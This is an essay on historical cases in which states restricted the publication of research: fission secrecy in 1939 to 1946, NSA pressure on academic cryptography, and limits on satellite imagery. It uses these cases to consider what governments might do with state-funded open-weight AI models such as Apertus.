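# When States Close Publicly Funded Research That Has Become Strategic, and What This Predicts for State-Funded Open AI Models

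## What does it mean for a state to close research it paid for?

Governments pay for much of the world's basic research, and the scientists who do it normally publish their findings openly. Sometimes a result, or the prospect of one, gains military or economic value, and officials try to stop or limit its publication. US officials made one such attempt in 1980.

That summer the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds basic research, was considering a grant to Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist who worked on encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, read the proposal and objected. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA's director wrote to the foundation that the probable results would seriously harm national security if Adleman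 published them openly, and proposed that Adleman talk to the NSA about funding. The foundation made the grant anyway in December, but required Adleman to report anything that might need classification, let the foundation review such results before he published them, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. If the government then declared the results secret, he had to help it secure his notes and papers.

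The grant that paid for the research also gave the government a way to hold it back. Closure here means any step that stops or limits the release of research that was, or would have been, open to all.

The subject matters again because some governments now pay for AI models and release them for anyone to download. Three precedents bear on what those governments might do if such a model became valuable to their armed forces or intelligence agencies. Physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. From the 1970s, American officials tried, mostly without success, to control academic cryptography. From the 1990s, the US government limited what private satellite companies could sell, then loosened the limits as foreign competitors caught up. Public money played a different part in each case, which complicates the comparison.

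### Open-weight models, and the ones that states fund

The kind of AI model that runs a chatbot consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, a long and expensive computation that adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights capture what the model has learned and determine how it behaves.

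An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some of these models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Anyone who has the file can use it without going back to the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and in the process remove the developer's safeguards. A licence may forbid this, but Özcan and colleagues think such terms are hard to enforce. The developer also cannot recall the file once other people have copies.

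"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can then use the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Companies built those models, whereas a state-funded open model is an open-weight model that its makers built largely with public money or public computing power. The standard example is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on text from more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 specialised chips at a time. They released nearly everything: the weights, the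 training code, the data preparation scripts, and intermediate copies of the model saved during training.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, says the Swiss project was prompted by the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 such chips. The team wanted Switzerland to keep some control over a technology the country expected to depend on. It also wanted to show that a large model could respect data rights and serve the public, and to let institutions without such a computer build on the model's components.

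None of this gives Switzerland an advantage over a rival, since a rival can also download Apertus or use one of the Chinese models. The case would be harder if a public laboratory trained a successor that found flaws in other countries' software better than anything those countries could get elsewhere. The government that paid for it would face roughly the choice the NSF faced with Adleman, but would have to make it before the release.

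### Who paid in the three precedents

Fission is a difficult case because the US government had paid for almost none of the early American research. AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, describes the early work as scattered, poorly funded programmes at universities and research institutes. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that private foundations supplied most of the American money in 1939 and 1940. The first federal payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. The Navy agreed to provide $100,000 that July, and a new federal defence research committee gave Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University a $40,000 contract in November. But the physicist Leo Szilard had begun urging his colleagues to keep fission secret in January 1939, a year before the first federal payment, so he was not acting on a government sponsor's instructions.

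Cryptography is a closer example of a state trying to restrain research it paid for. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed a system in which people publish one key, which others use to encrypt messages to them, and keep a second key secret to read those messages. They thanked the NSF for partial support. Adleman and Rivest (1978) also credited NSF grants, along with an Office of Naval Research grant for Adleman's share of the work. The Navy was therefore helping to fund a field that the NSA, another part of the American military, would soon try to restrain.

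Space Imaging, a private Colorado company, owned the Ikonos satellite, which could pick out objects about one metre across. The company needed a government licence to operate and relied on government purchases. In November 2001, UPI (2001) described it as struggling and reported that the Pentagon's mapping agency had signed a deal worth more than $1 million for its pictures of Afghanistan. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, noted that the deal added to the agency's existing commercial contracts. Satellite pictures are also more a product than research, but they belong in the comparison because the state tried to limit the release of information that anyone with the money could otherwise have bought.

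Strictly speaking, only the cryptography case shows a state trying to close research it had paid for, and public grants funded only part of that field. The three cases differ in who paid, but also in the decade, in how near war seemed and in how many foreigners could do the same work. If closure held in one case and failed in another, we cannot tell whether funding was the reason.

Funding does help explain what means each government had to restrict research. In 1939 there was no federal fission grant to attach conditions to, so anyone who wanted secrecy had to persuade the physicists. By 1980 the NSF could write conditions into an award letter. The government issued the licence Space Imaging needed and was also a major customer. A model trained with a public grant on a public supercomputer would probably give its government more means of control than any of these precedents did, at least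 until the model was released.

### Why public science is published, and when it becomes strategic

The economic case for paying for basic research is also a case for publishing it. Firms spend too little on basic research because much of the benefit goes to others, an effect economists call an externality, so governments pay for what firms won't. But others benefit only if they learn of the results, so a state that funded basic science and then kept it secret would lose most of the benefit it had paid for. Even in the letter to Adleman, the NSF treated openness as the default, writing that it expected classification of basic research only in very rare instances.

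What would make a government depart from this? Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a way to work out which goods and technologies deserve the attention of a state's leaders. They score an asset on three things and multiply:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the degree to which firms, or individual military branches, will handle the asset badly if left to themselves, because they don't bear all the costs or collect all the benefits. Nationalization is the degree to which these external costs and benefits go to one country and not to its rivals. The term doesn't refer to public ownership here.

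Because the three factors are multiplied together, a zero on any of them makes the total zero. An infantry machine gun is important, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so there is no wider effect for leaders to worry about. In a simplified table, Ding and Dafoe score each factor as one or zero. They give basic science publications a one for importance, a one for externality and a zero for nationalization, because the benefits are large and spill over to everybody. Recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, gets three ones from 1980 onwards.

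The externality can arise in several ways. Some industries are so hard to enter that whoever leads tends to stay ahead. In aircraft engines, for example, Chinese firms still trailed the top producers in 2020 despite heavy state support. Some technologies, such as railways, raise the productivity of a whole economy, as does basic science. Others leave a country dependent on a supplier who may cut it off. In the First World War, a British blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it used to make explosives.

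The last factor, nationalization, matters most for the question of closure. Strategic value is the military, intelligence or economic advantage a state expects from having something its rivals lack, and publication tends to remove that advantage. A uranium measurement published in an American journal is as useful in Berlin as in New York. When a state closes research, it tries to raise the nationalization score by restricting who can use the results.

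Closing research can succeed only while the rival has no other way to get the result. That depends partly on foreign availability, meaning whether rivals can already obtain an equivalent from a source the controlling state does not govern. It also depends on lead time, the time others would need to reach the same result on their own. Ding and Dafoe make the related argument that an asset's strategic level changes with how fast technology crosses borders.

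Their framework also explains why closing a strategic technology can be a mistake. A state may gain more by spreading the technology faster at home, which secrecy hinders. One of their examples is chipmaking machines. American firms held about half the world market, so export controls gave Washington leverage over China, but they could also shift sales and experience to competitors in Europe and Japan. On AI, they thought the railway-like benefits mattered most. They also doubted that an advanced military could hold a long lead in applications that draw directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition. They were writing in 2020 about much weaker systems, but their reasoning doesn't obviously depend on how strong the systems are.

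### The forms closure takes

Closure can range from a private agreement among scientists to a threat of prison. The main forms follow, roughly in order of increasing legal force.

1. Voluntary restraint: researchers or journals agree to withhold results although no law compels them. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's own account of the bomb project, traced the first efforts to restrict fission papers largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard.
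2. Prepublication review: authors show a manuscript to an agency before publication so that it can object. In the early 1980s cryptographers could send their papers to the NSA under a scheme that bound neither them nor the journals. A US executive order of June 2026 set up something similar for the most advanced AI systems, with up to 30 days of government vetting before release, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the order described participation as voluntary.
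3. Conditions on grants: the funder writes review or delay into the award, as the NSF did with Adleman.
4. Buying up the output: the government becomes the only customer. Under the Ikonos deal, UPI reported, the Pentagon kept pictures of Afghanistan from the public until at least January 2002.
5. Licence conditions: a company may operate only if it accepts limits. American satellite licences came with "shutter control", a power to halt the collection of images when senior cabinet members agreed that national security or foreign policy was at risk.
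6. Export control: the government requires a licence to send goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign persons. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department did this to two AI models from the company Anthropic. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.
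7. Classification: the government formally decides that information is secret and punishes disclosure. The nearest thing in academic cryptography was a patent secrecy order. In 1978 the US Patent Office told George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his own encryption device.

The ranking is by compulsion, which is a poor guide to how much is withheld from the public. The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order after about two months, amid public protests. The Ikonos contract involved no order, but it took commercial pictures of a whole country off the market during a war.

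Officials may even prefer a weaker form of closure because a stronger one might not survive a legal challenge. Before the Ikonos purchase, according to Simpson in *Coverage of Terrorism*, an association of broadcast news directors had promised to sue the first time the government used shutter control. They considered it prior restraint, a ban on publishing before the fact, which the US Supreme Court has almost never allowed. When the bombing of Afghanistan began, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the images instead of using shutter control. Critics called this censorship in disguise and a company representative called it a solid business transaction, and it may well have been both. The contract kept the images from the press much as an order would have, but gave the news directors no order to challenge.

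## Why did physicists stop publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, and did it help?

In 1935, more than three years before anyone discovered that uranium could split, Szilard already wanted physicists to keep some of their results secret. He thought that one nuclear reaction might set off the next and release enormous energy. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on the participants' papers, describes how Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share the dangerous results only with each other. Senior British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his reaction could not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected he was after money, because he had taken out a patent.

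Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. Chemists in Berlin had found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, can split a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released new neutrons, and enough of those split other nuclei, the reaction would keep growing on its own. Some neutrons always escape, and surrounding material absorbs others, so one new neutron per fission would be too few. Whether a reactor or a bomb was possible depended partly on how far the true number exceeded one.

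Szilard asked a Columbia colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that any evidence that a chain reaction was possible should stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, a volume on European émigrés in America, that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called that remote. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

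### The attempt that failed in 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group, in Paris. Their surviving letters show that this first approach was tentative. Szilard called his letter merely a precaution in case he had to send a cable some weeks later. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be very dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and that a few physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep the subject out of the journals but had not yet decided. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy. The French waited for Szilard's cable, which did not come, and carried on with their work.

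Szilard meanwhile borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium to produce neutrons. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn saw that fission releases new neutrons. Fermi's group at Columbia confirmed it by a different method. Both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority, and the journal agreed to wait.

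Then they learned that Joliot's team had just published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi concluded that they no longer had a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that continued American silence would force Joliot to join, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the Columbia physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

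While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends came close to an international agreement. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, to fix the date of their discovery, but that the journals delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed too. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back.

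Joliot rejected the plan within about a week. Smyth attributed his refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the plan. Weart instead points to an American press release of 24 February about the Carnegie group's work, which Joliot cited in his first cable as proof that the news was already out. But the release described neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction, so the French were partly reacting to a leak of a different result from the one the plan was meant to protect.

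Joliot explained his refusal in a letter of 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question, and Szilard had not reached them all. Newspapers and journals had already explained how much energy fission might release. His colleagues later recalled other motives. They feared that competitors would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was closer than a bomb. They also found it hard to believe in a pact that only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group seemed to be promoting. Joliot's letter is the better evidence because he wrote it at the time, although he might well have left out his worries about priority when declining such a request.

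Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish, by Szilard's account partly because Rabi mistakenly thought the secret was out. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence.

On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the German Army Ordnance Office took over the research on 1 September 1939 after receiving such letters. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's campaign disastrous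 for this reason. That may be too strong, since fission was discovered in Germany and physicists there could have measured the neutrons themselves. But the French paper certainly saved them some time.

### Why the second attempt worked

When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, mostly continued. Szilard had written to Joliot in July that they might set up "a sort of second line of defense" if dangerous questions arose, and he began to do so in the following months.

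Leo Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor built of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He wanted secrecy, but he also wanted to use the paper to press the government to act, because its uranium committee had done almost nothing for months. Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which an intermediary passed to President Roosevelt, warning that the paper would be published unless someone delayed it.

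The government did little to restrict publication. At a meeting on 27 April, an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves as they thought necessary. Weart concludes that the government itself would do nothing. Szilard's correspondence with John Tate, the journal's editor, and Mitchell, its publications manager, suggests a slightly larger official role. On 23 May, Szilard told Tate that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, had asked him to delay this paper and a shorter version of it. Szilard warned Tate that more such papers were on the way, but Briggs had no procedure for handling them.

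The next dispute was over graphite. Neutrons leave a split nucleus too fast to split other nuclei efficiently, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator to slow them down. Ordinary water slows neutrons but absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, absorbs very few but was extremely scarce. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, and would work if it absorbed almost no neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that graphite's absorption was very low. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing the year before, asked Fermi to withhold the result.

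Late in May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Most natural uranium is a form called uranium-238, which does not readily split. Turner argued that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and turn, in steps, into a new element, later named plutonium, that would split. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

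But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first new element in Turner's chain. They had not noticed that their work was relevant to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument over secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that a committee should review papers before publication. He made the proposal at a division of the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academy of Sciences that advises on research, which he had recently joined. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. The council set up a Reference Committee under L. P. Eisenhart to cover all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

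An editor who had doubts about a manuscript sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other five members of his subcommittee, who judged whether the journal should print it, and then told the editor the outcome. Journals published the harmless papers, while sensitive ones went only to a small number of researchers. Breit told editors that he hoped to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Neither authors nor journals had any legal duty to take part in this prepublication review. Weart describes the procedure as free of government participation, which is nearly right, but Briggs, who ran a federal laboratory as well as the uranium committee, sat on the subcommittee.

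The war was the main reason physicists accepted in June 1940 the limits on publication that Fermi and Joliot had rejected a year earlier. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". Competition from abroad had also eased. In 1939 an American who held back a result could expect a Frenchman to publish it. By the summer of 1940 the British, French and German laboratories had all gone quiet, so holding back a result probably carried much less risk for an author. Since nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, Breit needed the cooperation of only a few editors.

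The plan also offered some protection to people whose careers depended on publication. Szilard had worried about this for months. In a letter to Briggs, he suggested paying young physicists extra for work they could not publish, because they had not yet made their names. Breit could offer only a recorded date and a promise of later credit, but authors complied. Smyth called the arrangement very successful, and it was nominally still running in June 1945. By then few papers were coming in, because most American physicists had long since gone into war work.

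### Did the withheld graphite result mislead Germany?

Much of the basic science was public before Breit's committee existed. Weart lists the main steps towards the bomb, some of which appear below.

| Finding | Date | Who reached it | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Researchers in Germany, Denmark and Sweden | Yes |
| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | Groups in New York and Paris | Yes |
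| A reactor will work if it has a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | Szilard, the Paris group, Heisenberg in Germany, several Soviet groups | No |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Anderson and Fermi | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | Turner | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls in Britain | No |

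The third finding shows that secrecy could achieve little for some results. Groups in four countries reached it independently, including the German group Szilard most wanted to keep it from. Withholding a result could matter only if other groups were likely to miss it or be slow to find it.

Secrecy most plausibly helped by keeping Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite from the Germans. In January 1941 two physicists in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. The German project gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart argued in 1976 that if Fermi had published his measurement, the Germans might have seen that their own was wrong, and that this might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

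This argument assumes that Bothe made a mistake that a more accurate figure would have exposed. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) gives the usual account, in which Bothe and Jensen left air gaps between their graphite bricks and didn't realise that the bricks contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The physicist Patrick Park and his colleagues have since examined both countries' wartime reports and reject much of this account. According to *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, a summary of their work by the journal EPJ, Bothe and Fermi got equally pessimistic results in January 1941 that discouraged them both. Both programmes also used incorrect values for how carbon absorbs and scatters neutrons.

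Park's team thinks the raw material made the difference. EPJ Plus reports that American manufacturers could make very pure graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. German manufacturers used coal, and their graphite contained more boron. If so, Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, and Germany's decision to drop graphite was reasonable.

If Park is right, the benefit of withholding Fermi's number was smaller, but not zero. The Germans would have learned from a published American figure that somebody's graphite was good enough, and they might have looked for a purer supply. They would still have had to make it in wartime, in competition with everything else the army wanted. Secrecy therefore denied them at most a strong hint. It may also have misled British physicists, who, Weart notes, continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

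The case for withholding Turner's paper is harder to judge. The Berkeley letter had already revealed the first step. By 28 December 1940, the British physicist John Cockcroft was suggesting in a letter that someone investigate plutonium. Turner was therefore perhaps seven months ahead of a well-informed foreign physicist, although Cockcroft had American contacts that a German would have lacked.

A stronger argument for the restraint is that it held back many results at once. After June 1940 German physicists could not read Fermi's later measurements, Szilard's reactor calculations or the papers that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted in January and March 1941 to report the discovery of plutonium. A competent group would have gained something from reading them together, though nobody can say how much. The restraint did little harm to American physicists because they could still share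 the work with one another.

### What Flerov noticed

The best-known drawback of the secrecy is that a Soviet physicist noticed it. In 1940, Georgii Flerov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. When Germany invaded in 1941, Soviet nuclear research stopped and most physicists turned to war work. Flerov thought this was a mistake. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he had already failed to persuade colleagues and officials when he looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

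The silence probably did much less than espionage to start the Soviet project. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's research, reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941, seven months before Flerov's letter, that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence also obtained the report in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. The reviewer doubted that the letter would have made a difference by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also credit the intelligence reports with changing the Kremlin's mind.

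Published work had not persuaded the Soviet government either. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) proposed military research on atomic energy, relying mostly on papers from abroad. Leading Soviet scientists thought the idea impractical (Wilson Center, *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*), and the state declined to start a weapons programme. A year later, Flerov could infer from the absence of new fission papers that foreign governments took the idea seriously, which the earlier papers could not have shown him.

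Even then, Stalin approved just a small programme in late 1942, and Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, had to plead for more support. The crash programme began only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

It is also unclear how much of the silence Breit caused. By 1942 most American physicists were working on radar, the bomb or other war projects and had little to publish, so the journals would have carried fewer papers even if Breit had approved every manuscript. Secrecy made the gap more complete in fission, the subject Flerov was looking for, but he might well have noticed it anyway.

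### From a private agreement to a federal law

Once the government began to pay for fission research on a large scale, it also took control of secrecy. Officials soon applied it to some of the people who had first asked for it. In the spring of 1940, Briggs at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi from a meeting on their own work because the matter was secret. That June he dissolved an advisory group they belonged to, explaining that Congress might object if the project failed after foreigners had recommended it.

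*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a *Physics Today* review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, says the scientists' self-censorship rapidly gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The project's managers divided up information so that each person learned only what the job required. This was nearly the opposite of what Szilard had wanted, which was for trusted laboratories to share everything with one another.

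The wartime rules for the press remained voluntary. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that from 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American periodicals not to discuss atomic energy, but could not punish those that did. The Espionage Act of 1917 allowed the government to prosecute a soldier or scientist who leaked defence secrets, but the government almost never used it against newspapers, partly because a trial would have drawn attention to the leak.

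Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project. It was meant to satisfy journalists and physicists and to show the project's own scientists what they could now safely discuss. The report left out most of the chemistry of plutonium and was deliberately vague about how the bombs worked. It still helped the Soviet project, whose leaders used it along with stolen documents to choose between possible methods.

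Nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, soon worked out part of what had been omitted. They deduced from the Smyth Report and the open literature that one could set off a bomb by squeezing its core inwards from all sides. This method, called implosion, had been used at Nagasaki and was still secret. They described it in a book and sent the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the department not to comment, since asking for particular cuts would tell the authors which guesses were right. The department nevertheless insisted that they remove the passage, and they did. The empty journals had created much the same problem, because visible censorship can show an attentive reader where to look.

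The papers that physicists had voluntarily withheld came out with little formality. In March 1946 Tate sent 18 of them to the printer, including the two on the discovery of plutonium. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters in which he asked other physicists whether he should stop. Richard Tolman, who had led the project's declassification committee, replied that neither the authors nor the editor had any legal obligation to consult anyone, but that a prudent editor would seek advice. Many of the papers appeared in the April issue, five years after Seaborg's group had submitted the plutonium results. Seaborg and McMillan still received the credit, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. Szilard checked his own 1940 paper against the Army's declassification guide, which he told Tate was itself secret, and found nothing in the paper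 that needed to stay secret.

Tolman's answer would soon have been out of date, because later in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The Act, which took effect in January 1947, created a category called "restricted data" that covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but restricted data was secret from the start and stayed secret until the government expressly declassified it. Many people read the law as covering even a design that a private citizen had worked out alone, and the most serious offences carried the death penalty.

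Scientists from the Manhattan Project had campaigned against such restrictions. They argued that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, and that secrecy would delay them only a little while badly harming American research. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after starting its crash programme, about as long as the Americans had taken. Soviet physicists knew that a bomb would work and had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a spy on the British team at Los Alamos. We therefore cannot tell from this episode how long they would have needed without the leaks, and the new law came too late to stop the most damaging ones.

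The 1946 Act also barred the US government from sharing restricted data with any other country, including Britain. The two countries had begun exchanging information in 1940, and a British review in 1941 had helped persuade American officials that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt had then agreed to a complete exchange. British scientists went home with much of what they had learned, and their government decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress amended the law in 1958 to let the two countries share weapons information again.

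## Why did the US government fail to control academic cryptography?

The Atomic Energy Act gave the US government control over nuclear information from the moment anyone thought of it, but Congress never passed a similar law for cryptography. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) explains that the law against revealing official codes covered only classified information and applied only after publication. When university researchers began designing strong codes in the 1970s, the NSA had to rely on arms-export rules, patent law and whatever influence it had over research grants.

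### What the NSA feared

Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, lets two people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Until then, somebody had to deliver the key. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at MIT the next year, each user picks two large prime numbers, publishes their product and keeps the primes secret. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. The user publishes the product, 33, and a power, 3. To send the message 4, a stranger raises it to the third power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The user raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can easily work out that the right power is 7. In 1977, nobody had a practical way to work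 out the primes from the product if they had fifty digits or more.

The NSA worried mostly that academic research would make its own eavesdropping harder. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for newcomers to the agency, Boak (1981) explained that if first-rate American mathematicians published on codes, and especially on codebreaking, the foreign governments whose messages the NSA was reading might learn from them and improve their security. Boak thought it possible but less likely that an academic would publish a way to break American codes. He also warned his listeners not to think only of the Soviet Union, which already had sophisticated codes, because information of little use to Moscow could be extremely valuable to other countries.

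Code machines also stay in service for a long time. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030, while some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. New theory published in open journals could shorten the useful life of the older machines.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who took over the NSA in July 1977, was puzzled that academics cared about cryptography. He told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who wrote a history of the dispute for Stanford's magazine, that the only early buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers. When he went to California to ask researchers why they were interested, they told him that businesses were starting to connect their computers and would need protection that the government was not going to provide. Hellman had already argued that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national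 security.

### A warning about arms exports

In the month Inman arrived, a man named J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included more of his group's work. Meyer pointed out that encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them, and warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the law. He gave only his home address, but two reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

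Meyer's reading of the rules had some basis, and a lecture in upstate New York could have counted as an arms export. According to Pierce, the regulations listed cryptographic devices as munitions, and "technical data" included any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make them. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) adds that officials had applied the rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might attend.

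Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, told Hellman he thought publication was legal and a prosecution might well fail under the First Amendment. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him if he lost. Schwartz also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, present their own papers, since a long court case would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. In October they stood on stage while Hellman read the papers for them, and the government did nothing.

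The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that Meyer wrote the letter on his own initiative, not as an official threat. That is probably right, although people inside the NSA were discussing the same use of the export rules at the time. The committee also found that the rules were so vague that they discouraged research by themselves.

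The threat then lost most of its legal force. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the NSA still maintained that the rules allowed such restraint. Officials continued to use the rules in other fields, where the threat could work on researchers who were unwilling to challenge it. In August 1982, Pierce notes, the threat of export penalties forced the removal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego.

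Meyer was also too late. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August 1977, two months before the Cornell meeting, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. Corrigan-Gibbs puts the number of requests at 7,000.

### Secrecy orders on patents

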